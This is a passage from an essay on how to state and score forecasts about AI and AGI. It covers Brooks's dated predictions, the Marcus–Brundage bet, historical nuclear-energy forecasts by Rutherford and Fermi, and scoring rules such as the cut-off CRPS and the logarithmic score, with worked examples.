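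A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right if its date is late enough. Someone who copied Brooks's list and changed every such date to 2100 would do at least as well as he does on each, while telling readers much less. The problem is growing as more of his predictions are settled. Only two of the dates still open are "by" dates: a big city banning human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and dexterous robot hands being generally available by 2040, to which he added "I hope!" If robotics and spaceflight made no further progress before 2050, he would get those two wrong and all the others right.

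Brooks seems aware that a "no earlier than" date can be technically correct but still too hopeful. In an early scorecard, he counted 14 correct predictions and one that was too pessimistic, and said he might use a separate color for dates that had passed years before without the event happening. Probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045, would be more informative, because a forecaster would then lose points for expecting an event much too late as well as much too early.

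Grading predictions before their deadlines adds a smaller risk. The risk is slight for Waymo, which is very unlikely to reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. But Brooks has also marked as correct his prediction that no regular Hyperloop service (high-speed travel through tubes) would run between two cities before 2050, because the last company trying to build one had closed. A new company could still try in the more than twenty years left.

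### Doubts about the method of building AI

Some of Brooks's newer predictions are about methods as well as dates. He argues that companies trying to teach humanoid robots to use their hands are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, and he is confident of this for at least the next ten years. He also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". It is hard to know what would prove this wrong, because "pathetic" is not a measurement. Brooks first posted this prediction with four others in 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and noted there that none of them was about what might happen after the ten years.

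Many AI researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up means using bigger models, more data and more computation.

The 76% is the share of respondents who gave this answer, not the probability that AGI will fail to appear, and each of them could have had a different probability in mind. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI in 2028 could have given the same answer as someone who thought it would take a century, so the result doesn't show that respondents expected AGI to take a long time. They may also have disagreed about what counts as scaling up a current approach. If a laboratory keeps the same kind of network but finds a much better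 way to train it, one researcher might call that scaling and another might call it a new method.

### LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and helped invent the neural networks that computers use to recognize images. He thinks large language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). These systems learn how the physical world works well enough to predict the results of an action.

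Yann LeCun said in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that the next breakthrough in AI would not come from language models, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. His evidence was that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do tasks without being trained for them. He accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but said that these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

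Less than six weeks later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that counts as a breakthrough in AI, LeCun's prediction was wrong. He could answer that he had already excluded mathematics and meant a breakthrough in dealing with the physical world. That is a plausible reading of the whole speech, but it makes the prediction much weaker than its headline version. It would help if LeCun named a task, such as driving in an unfamiliar city after 20 hours of practice, and said which kinds of system he expected to fail at it.

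### Marcus and the bet with Brundage

Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger won't fix this. In February 2025 Fortune published an article by him under a headline that included the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI.

Marcus also makes claims about timing, and these have held up well. After Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet against it. An investor then proposed raising the stakes, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Like Brooks, he grades his own predictions, and he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence"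 predictions for 2025 as correct.

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if outside judges find that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three more require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage therefore can't win unless AI does at least one of those three.

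If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Let *p* be the probability that AI does eight of the tasks in time. In money terms the bet is worth making for Brundage only if

2,000*p* > 20,000(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus only has to think that it is below 91%, so accepting these terms reveals almost nothing about his own forecast. The money is also a weaker signal than it looks, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. They are really betting on who picks the charities.

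In January 2025, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, giving Marcus an 83% chance. The site's forecasters also thought it 96% likely that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. These forecasts are compatible because the second allows more time and requires far fewer tasks.

The bet is still open. In the same predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. The outcome won't settle whether he is right about methods, because the bet doesn't specify any. If a neurosymbolic system did nine of the tasks in 2027, he would lose but feel vindicated about the method. If no system did eight, he would win, but language models might still do so in 2029.

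### Defining the route

The reactions to the Riemann proof show how much depends on describing the method precisely. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Alpöge had gotten Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis. The title is sarcastic and aimed at people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots".

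Two days later, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, which Marcus classes as symbolic AI, and to Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for Lean. Marcus thinks little of this will carry over to biology, business or robotics, where nothing can check an answer the way Lean checks a proof.

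Both descriptions are reasonable. But whether the proof counts as a success for "present methods" depends on which method a skeptic had in mind:

| The method | Did it prove the Riemann hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| A network trained only to predict text, working alone | No |
| A language model that can use tools such as Lean, without expert guidance | No |
| A language model that can use such tools, guided by an expert | Yes |

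If the skeptic doesn't choose a row in advance, both sides can choose one afterwards. An optimist can call anything that contains a language model a success for language models, even if most of the work happens in other software. A skeptic can say that any system that succeeds must have contained something extra, which was responsible for the success. "Present methods" is especially open to this because its meaning changes each year. Someone who said in 2020 that present methods would fail was talking about models that mostly predicted text. The same claim made today covers models that also learn by trial and error and run other programs.

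A usable definition of "present methods" has to specify at least the kind of network, how developers may train it, which tools it may use and how much human help it may receive. It also has to fix the amount of computation, because otherwise a failure may show only that nobody had used enough.

### Scoring a route claim as a conditional forecast

Adding a date to a route claim, as in "No language model will do this by the end of 2030," is the simplest way to make it scorable, but it mixes doubt about the method with doubt about whether anyone will try it properly. If investors lose interest in 2027, the prediction comes true even though the method never had a fair test.

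A *conditional forecast* deals with this by stating what would have to happen for the test to be fair. For example, a forecaster might say, "If a laboratory trains a language model with at least 100 times as much computation as any model had in 2026, there is a 10% chance that it will do eight of the ten tasks within a year." If no laboratory trains such a model by an agreed date, the forecast is void; otherwise, it receives a Brier score as usual.

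Voiding the forecast doesn't tempt anyone to exaggerate. The expected penalty is the ordinary one multiplied by *c*, the probability that the condition is met:

*c* × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²]

Here *p* and *q* are again the believed and announced chances of success, this time assuming the condition is met. As long as *c* is above zero and the forecaster can't influence it, announcing *p* is still the best choice.

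But a skeptic has to choose the condition carefully. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that more computation would produce AGI. She expects laboratories to keep going if they see it working, but gives only a 25% chance that they will keep going if it isn't. The chance that they keep going and it works is 20%. The chance that they keep going and it doesn't work is 80% × 25%, which is also 20%. She should therefore forecast a 50% chance that it works if they keep going, even though she is quite skeptical of the method. The forecast would also tend to be void when she was right, because the laboratories would probably have stopped. A better condition is one that will probably be met whether or not the method is working, such as the completion of a training run that a laboratory has already paid for.

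A different conditional fits LeCun's claim about where the next breakthrough will come from: "If any machine does this by 2035, a language model will not be the first." This forecast can be scored only if some machine succeeds by then. Pairing it with an ordinary forecast of whether any machine will succeed by 2035 separates doubts about timing from doubts about method.

Suppose Elena gives an 80% chance that some machine will reach AGI by 2035, and a 10% chance that the first will be a language model if one does. Victor gives a 10% chance that any machine will reach AGI by 2035, and an 80% chance that the first will be a language model if one does. Both therefore give an 8% chance that a language model will get there first by 2035, so asking only about that outcome would not distinguish their views. If a world model is the first to reach AGI, in 2033, Elena's penalties are 0.04 for timing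 and 0.01 for method, and Victor's are 0.81 and 0.64. If nothing has reached AGI by the end of 2035, Elena's penalty for timing is 0.64 and Victor's is 0.01, and neither gets a score for method.

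## The view that past failures should count against new impossibility claims

One can judge a skeptic's prediction by how similar predictions turned out in the past, rather than by the skeptic's reasons. Eminent scientists have dismissed technologies that arrived soon afterwards, and some writers conclude that new dismissals deserve little trust.

The best-known version comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future*. Clarke's first law is that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". The book describes two kinds of error. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, which Clarke (1962) discusses in *Hazards of Prophecy*, the forecaster reasons well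 from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. A careful critic can catch a failure of nerve at the time, but the only protection against a failure of imagination is to leave some probability for undiscovered facts.

Clarke's law covers only impossibility claims, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied the same history to claims about timing. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to leading scientists. In his view, an expert who says "fifty years" is mostly reporting that they don't see how to do it, and this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. If experts say "decades away" 90% of the time in both cases, the remark will often be true, but hearing it shouldn't change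 how likely anyone thinks each case is.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. People may hesitate in public for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the panel's confidence was unfounded. But the question is a good one, because anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should be able to name something AI won't be able to do within two years.

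The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more modest conclusion in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eminent scientists have confidently said that certain technologies were impossible or very far off.
2. Some of those technologies arrived within a few years.
3. Scientists who say such things today may be wrong in the same way.
4. Therefore, a confident denial is a reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it".

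Ord's argument requires far fewer past failures than Clarke's law does. Clarke's law is true only if most such impossibility claims turn out to be wrong, but Ord's conclusion would hold even if only one in twenty did, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

Michael Aird replied to Ord and Yudkowsky in a 2020 online forum post, *Failures in technology forecasting*. He agreed with Ord's conclusion but doubted that the examples support it as clearly as they seem to. Clarke, Yudkowsky and Ord all rely on the example of nuclear energy, so their argument depends heavily on what two physicists said about it.

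### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about turning one element into another by firing particles at it. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two physicists at the same meeting, had built a machine that fired protons. According to the Times report, reprinted by the physics blog Backreaction in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford said that a collision might release far more energy than the proton supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He added that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

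The words "in this way" make the first remark a route claim, and that claim is still correct. Most of the protons cause no reaction, so the machine uses far more energy than it gets back. The blog compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

The moonshine remark is broader than Rutherford's calculation about protons. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), left out the calculation and called all hopes of power from transmutation "the merest moonshine". Taken as a claim about every method, that was false. Newspapers further away were blunter. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a 56-word cable, said the hope of releasing energy by splitting the atom had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. A New York Herald Tribune headline, recorded by Today in Science History, called an atom-powered world absurd.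 Readers of these papers could easily have concluded that science had ruled out nuclear power, which is much more than Rutherford's calculation showed.

Rutherford may not have believed even the broad version. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford understood that neutrons might release nuclear energy, but played this down because he feared a terrible weapon. If so, the remark isn't evidence of how well he could forecast. Ord replies in a footnote that the public still couldn't trust what a leading authority said. That is a fair reply for someone deciding whether to rely on an expert's statement, but it doesn't help estimate how often experts are honestly mistaken.

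The lag also depends on which statement and which event a scorer chooses. Time's *England's Intelligentsia* reported Rutherford dismissing the idea at a meeting in Liverpool in 1923. The first reactor started in Chicago on December 2, 1942, nine years after the Leicester speech but 19 years after the Liverpool meeting. It produced only about half a watt at first, so if the event is a useful "source of power", the better date is December 1951, when a reactor first generated usable electricity.

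### Szilard's chain reaction

According to The New York Review of Books, the physicist Leo Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. By his own account, Szilard was crossing a street when he saw how someone might do it. A nucleus repels protons, because both are positively charged, but it doesn't repel neutrons, which have no charge. If a neutron could split an atom of some element and release two more neutrons, and each of those split another atom, the number of splits would double at every step, passing a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. A machine would have to supply only the first few neutrons, so Rutherford's calculation would no longer apply.

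Ord writes that this happened "the very next morning", though his footnote says that people dispute the exact date and how much Szilard had worked out. Szilard certainly didn't know of an element that would behave like this. A patent he filed in 1934 proposed a chain of reactions in carbon and beryllium that would not have worked. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence that neutrons split uranium until the end of 1938. So Szilard may have spotted the gap in Rutherford's reasoning within a day, but nobody found a suitable material for another five years.

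Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that pessimists often imagine one way to build something, find a step that looks too hard, and wrongly conclude that nobody will ever build it, even though any other way would do. For example, if there are five independent ways to try to reach a goal and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This is a good reason not to conclude that a goal is impossible because one route to it looks blocked. The argument doesn't apply to an obstacle that blocks every route, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines.

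### Fermi's ten percent

In early 1939, soon after the news that uranium could be split, Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take chain reactions seriously. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", according to the account Yudkowsky quotes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, which could perhaps lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and when Fermi said ten percent, Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

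Yudkowsky's 2017 essay describes Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but Fermi was estimating the probability of a physical fact that nobody had yet measured. He didn't claim that a chain reaction was impossible, because he gave it a 10% chance, and he made no claim about timing, because he gave no date. Since a chain reaction proved possible, his Brier penalty is 0.81, but as Aird points out, judging Fermi would require a larger set of his predictions that weren't selected because they failed.

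A critic can still ask whether 10% was reasonable given what physicists knew in 1939. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that it was too low, because known physics made a chain reaction the default expectation and Fermi had no physical reason to doubt it. A few weeks later, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, he accepted that the estimate might have been justifiable, because every practical route to a bomb may have depended on uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. If it decayed somewhat faster, almost none would be left, and Fermi's doubts would now look justified.

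Fermi is still criticized despite this concession. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks what physical argument Fermi had for saying "Nuts!" It dismisses later defenses of him, arguing that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. But people can also find plausible arguments for things that are false, so a defense of Fermi's estimate has to be judged on the evidence of 1939. His 10% estimate seems defensible on that evidence, but saying "Nuts!" does not.

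Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said around 1940 that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years away. That would be a timing claim, and a very bad one. But Yudkowsky admits he didn't keep the citation, so the remark shouldn't count against Fermi until someone finds the source.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: no net energy from firing protons at atoms | Route claim | Has held up |
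| Rutherford, 1933, in the broad version: no power from transforming atoms | Impossibility claim, if he meant "ever" | False |
| Fermi, 1939: a 10% chance of a chain reaction in uranium | Probability with no date | Brier penalty of 0.81, but defensible |
| Fermi, around 1940: fifty years away | Timing claim | False, if he said it |

### Misread words and provoked inventors

Aird thinks Fermi's phrase misled people more than his estimate did, since "remote possibility" sounds like much less than 10%. A commenter replied that this hardly matters to the listener, because the public can't learn whether a technology is close from experts who privately think 10% but say "remote". The commenter is right about that, but vague wording is easier to fix than bad judgment, because the listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did.

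The same commenter also argued that even an estimate of 10% shows how hard such forecasts are, because one of the world's best physicists thought a chain reaction unlikely four years before he produced one. This supports Yudkowsky's point that experts often lack the information they need. But Ord and Yudkowsky are warning against forecasters who don't admit their ignorance, and a forecaster who says 10% has admitted some of it.

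A similar doubt applies to their other main example. Ord and Yudkowsky both repeat the story that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. The evidence is a speech that Wright gave in 1908, after he had flown. Aird suggests that Wright may have embellished the story, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration in 1901 rather than making a forecast.

Aird next objects that Rutherford's denial may have helped bring about its own failure, since it annoyed Szilard into looking for a way around it. He thought this made the failure less surprising. A commenter replied that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that a dismissive remark would inspire a great discovery, and that if denials regularly backfire, people should trust them even less. Aird partly accepted this. The provocation probably made little difference anyway, because Hahn and Strassmann weren't responding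 to Rutherford, and soon after they published, a team in Paris showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The claim that the bomb surprised nearly everyone is also somewhat exaggerated. Yudkowsky writes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. People did learn then that the bomb existed, but Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, calls it a misconception that nobody outside secret circles had thought of such weapons before. Aird adds that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programs.

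### How often denials fail

How Ord and Yudkowsky found their examples would matter even if every example were perfect. Aird counts four cases in all and guesses that the two writers either searched for failed forecasts or remembered the ones that supported their point.

How the examples of failed denials were chosen matters more than how few there are. Suppose experts have confidently ruled out 1,000 technologies. If 1% of these denials were wrong, there would be about ten failures, and a 99% chance of at least four. If 99% were wrong, there would be about 990. A writer who wants four examples can find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence about the failure rate. Four denials drawn at random would be strong evidence. The chance that all four were wrong would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if the failure rate were 1%, and 0.99⁴, or about 96%, if it were 99%.

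One reply to Aird starts from a fixed list to try to avoid the problem. If nuclear weapons and aircraft are both among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost everyone by surprise. This does give a minimum from hand-picked cases, but it is a share of the technologies that arrived. A skeptic's reliability depends on the share of impossibility claims that turned out to be wrong, which the list can't show because it leaves out technologies that experts correctly ruled out.

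People who defend impossibility claims can also be selective in their examples. A commenter on *Why is this style of pessimism repeatedly wrong?* offered perpetual motion machines, faster-than-light travel and a cure for aging as cases in which the pessimists have been right so far. Critics of Yudkowsky can be selective too. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) set out to describe the predictions that had guided Yudkowsky's career, picked the first examples that came to mind, and then realized he wasn't sure he could defend the choice.

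One clear failure is enough to show that a leading expert's confident denial doesn't settle the matter, and the broad version of Rutherford's remark probably qualifies. But a list of failures can't support Clarke's claim that such denials are "very probably wrong", because it leaves out the denials that held. It also can't show that a particular argument is mistaken, so Landgrebe and Smith could accept every example here and still be right about AGI.

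Measuring how often negative predictions fail requires a record that also includes the ones that held up, preferably written down before anyone knew the results. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends that people read lists of failed negative predictions and record plenty of their own.

We can accept Ord's conclusion without such a record. He goes too far when he says the experts' track record isn't good enough, because four hand-picked cases aren't a track record. But anyone who wants to risk lives on a denial needs good evidence that denials like it almost never fail, and the examples Ord and Yudkowsky chose are enough to show that nobody should assume this.

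## The view that one probability forecast should cover both never and when

Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at 10% but gave no date, while Rodney Brooks labels predictions with "no earlier than" dates and no probabilities. A forecaster can supply both by stating, for every future date *s*, the cumulative probability *F*(*s*) that the event will have happened by then. If the resulting curve levels off at 30%, the other 70% is the probability that the event never happens.

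Ruth and Karim, the two skeptics who advised the research institute, have curves that cross, so neither is simply "more skeptical" than the other. Ruth's climbs to 30% within ten years and then stays flat, while Karim's is at only 5% by then but eventually reaches 100%. Drawing a curve also makes forecasters divide their doubt between "never" and "not soon". Someone who says that AGI is "impossible, and decades away in any case" would have to decide how much probability to give each claim.

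Some people already forecast AI in roughly this way. Ord's *Broad timelines* argues for planning around a wide spread of dates instead of a single year, and uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after that. That left 24% for everything later, from someone well known for expecting AI soon. (Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier.)

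### Scoring a whole curve

Every date on the curve is a yes-or-no forecast, so a scorer can work out the Brier score at each date and add them all up. The total is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*x*(*s*) − *F*(*s*))² d*s*, over all dates *s* from 0 onward

Here *x*(*s*) is 0 before the event happens and 1 from then on. Forecasters lose points before the event for any probability they gave to its having happened already, and afterwards for any probability they gave to its not having happened yet. The score is in units of time. For someone who names a single date with certainty, it equals the size of the error, so if they say year 6 and the event comes in year 4, the penalty is two years.

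The full CRPS can't cope with "never". Suppose a forecaster's curve levels off at 70% and the event then happens. The forecaster loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for every later year, forever, so the total is infinite. Taggart and colleagues use a version that stops at a horizon, *h*:

Cut-off CRPS = ∫ (*x*(*s*) − *F*(*s*))² d*s*, from *s* = 0 to *s* = *h*

Scoring a forecast up to a horizon requires only the part of the probability curve before it. The scorer only has to know whether the event happened by then and, if so, when. The method also works when a forecaster thinks the event may never occur, and the score remains proper for dates up to the horizon.

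We can already score some AGI forecasts because their deadlines have passed. Someone who in 2015 gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2025 has a worse score than someone who gave 5%. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that, because AGI hasn't happened, nobody can judge forecasters on how accurately they predict it.

Flood forecasting shows that such scores can be informative even when the event is rare. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predict when an Australian river will first reach various flood levels. In more than 81% of 665 forecasts, the river stayed below even the minor flood level for all seven days. One system still scored better for that level, with an average penalty of 3.29 hours against 3.74, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the review makes a fair point about AGI, because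 scorers would have only one event to work with.

### Four forecasters over ten years

Suppose four people forecast when AI will first do some task, and the scorer sets a horizon of ten years. A says that it will never happen. B adds 2 percentage points a year, which comes to 20% by year 10. C adds 10 points a year and so reaches 100%. D is certain that it will happen in year 11, at the end of the year. Their cut-off CRPS penalties are:

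| Forecaster | Event comes at year 4 | No event by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: never | 6.00 | 0 |
| B: 2 points a year | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| C: 10 points a year | 0.93 | 3.33 |
| D: certainly in year 11 | 6.00 | 0 |

A's 6.00 is easy to check. For each of the six years after the event, A had said 0% when the right answer was 100%, which costs one point a year. For B, the sum has two parts:

∫₀⁴ (0.02*s*)² d*s* + ∫₄¹⁰ (1 − 0.02*s*)² d*s* = 0.01 + 4.44 = 4.45

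Even if B's probabilities are exactly right, A will get a better score than B about four times in five, because the event usually doesn't happen within ten years. B does better only on average, with an expected penalty of 0.87, against 1.00 for A and 3.00 for C. So a skeptic who says "never" and keeps being right may just be forecasting events that had a 20% chance, and it takes many questions to tell the difference.

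### Why never ties with later

A and D get the same penalty in both columns, and would for any other outcome, because their forecasts agree on every date up to year 10 and the score uses no later dates.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this with a rule that cuts off the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. If observation stops after ten years, then year 11, year 500 and never all become one outcome, "not yet". A and D have then made the same forecast, a 100% chance of "not yet". No score that uses only what happened during those ten years can be strictly proper with respect to differences after year ten.

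A scorer could still penalize A more for the bolder claim, but that would be a judgment about whether "never" is plausible. Ten years of waiting provide no evidence for that judgment, because the result fits D's forecast equally well. If the ten years pass without the event, A gets the same credit as D, who expects it the following year.

A longer horizon separates these two people but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the scorer chose a horizon of 20 years and the event comes at the end of year 12. D's penalty is 1.00 and A's is 8.00, but A ties with anyone who said year 21.

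Even a forecast question that runs through the next century doesn't separate "never" from "later". Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) runs until December 2199. In a snapshot from February 2025, its forecasters together put 1.7% beyond that date. This figure combines people who thought AGI impossible with any who expected it in the 23rd century, and readers can't tell how many held each view. A forecasting site could ask separately for the probability of never and publish the answer without scoring it. The blog post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* similarly suggests that people who think AGI may well never arrive should say so alongside their date.

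### Three ways to get unfinished cases wrong

In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, each product's lifetime is the sum of three random stretches of time. The forecasters Hannah and Penny both know how long the first two will last. Hannah also knows that the third lasts one month on average, while Penny thinks it averages half a month. Nobody with the same information can do better than Hannah in the long run, so any sound scoring method has to rank her first. Scoring only the products that had already failed put Penny ahead, and another reasonable-looking method makes the same mistake.

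| How the scorer treats the products | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for all of them to fail, then uses the full CRPS | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Scores only those that failed within four months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| Uses the "survival-CRPS" with a two-month horizon | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Uses the cut-off CRPS with a six-month horizon | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Uses the cut-off CRPS with a twelve-month horizon | 0.479 | 0.558 |

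Lower is better, so the second and third methods wrongly favor Penny.

Scoring only the early failures helps her because she always expects the last stretch to be short, and those products tend to be the ones where it happened to be. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same effect with an even worse forecaster. They took the best possible forecasts of a random quantity and created an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each one. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the best forecasts. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. They note that economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior skill, though a habitual pessimist also looks good when a crisis happens.

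Forecasters who know they will face this kind of review have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters face no penalty for false alarms and gain fame for correct warnings. A mild form of the problem appears in *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast events in society. Its timing score covers only events that did happen, all within about 90 days, so that score doesn't penalize a model for predicting other events that never happened. The test's separate score for probabilities should catch some of these errors.

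Skeptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If someone reviews only the tasks that AI still can't do, A will have a perfect record.

The survival-CRPS has a less obvious flaw. It includes the unfinished cases, but it penalizes forecasts that are too late more than forecasts that are too early. This is because it applies the full CRPS when the event happens before the horizon, which also counts doubt about dates after the horizon, but scores the forecast only up to the horizon when the event doesn't happen.

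A small example shows how much this can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event will come at either year 5 or year 30, with a 50% chance of each, and the horizon is year 10. Let *q* be the probability they announce for year 5. If the event comes then, the survival-CRPS is 25(1 − *q*)², because the forecast stays below certainty for the 25 years until year 30. If it doesn't, the penalty is only 5*q*². The expected penalty is 3.75 if the forecaster announces the 50% they believe, but 2.08 if they announce 83%. Under the cut-off CRPS, the two penalties are 5(1 − *q*)² and 5*q*², so announcing 50% gives the lowest expected penalty.

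The survival-CRPS does separate A from D. If the event comes at year 4, D's penalty is 7 and A's is infinite. But nothing in those ten years supports D's forecast of year 11 over A's "never", so this difference comes entirely from the flaw.

A third mistake is to fill gaps in the record with the forecaster's own opinion. Some scoring methods need an estimate of how likely an unfinished case was to finish soon after the scorer stopped watching. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proved that several such scores are proper when the estimates are correct. But scorers rarely know the correct estimates, and if they take them from the forecast they are grading, the forecaster influences the grade. Jonkers and colleagues tested five such scores in four simulated settings, and in one setting three of the scores ranked the true probabilities last out of five forecasts.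 A scorer of AI predictions would make the same mistake by counting an open "never" as a success because the skeptic's own argument implies that it will hold.

Even specialists often choose unsuitable measures. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has had to handle censored cases for decades. Yet when Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 recent papers in the field in *Position*, they judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fit the papers' own aims.

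### What the logarithmic score does to certainty

The logarithmic score looks only at how much probability the forecaster gave to the time when the event happened. Let *f*(*t*) be the slope of the curve at that time, in probability per year. The cut-off version is

−ln *f*(*t*) if the event comes at time *t*, before the horizon

−ln(1 − *F*(*h*)) if it hasn't come by the horizon

If the event happens in year 4, B's penalty is −ln 0.02 = 3.91 and C's is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. A and D gave that year no probability, so their penalties are infinite. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty if the event happens is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 9.2 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the forecast adds 2.3, so the penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0%, which is what a literal "never" means.

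This rule isn't especially hard on skeptics. If year 10 passes without the event, A and D receive no penalty, B's penalty is 0.22, and C's is infinite because C forecast the event with 100% probability.

The infinite penalty is defensible, because people who really give something a 0% chance should be willing to bet against it at any odds and stay at 0% whatever evidence turns up. Few people who say "never" mean that. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a practical compromise. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, and for forecasts of dates it adds a little probability across the whole range so that no date has zero.

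Extreme confidence still carries a large penalty under these limits when it is wrong. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the score by only 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.3 if it does. A skeptic gains from the more extreme forecast only if such events fail to happen more than about 250 times for each time they happen.

The cut-off CRPS seems better as the main score for AI forecasts, because it gives credit for forecasts that are close. Someone certain that the event will come in year 5 gets a CRPS penalty of one year if it comes in year 4, but an infinite logarithmic penalty. Reasonable people can disagree by a year about when AI first did something, so a score shouldn't treat a near miss as a complete failure. The logarithmic score is useful as a second check, since it exposes people who say 0% or 100% too freely.

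### Expected dates and percentiles

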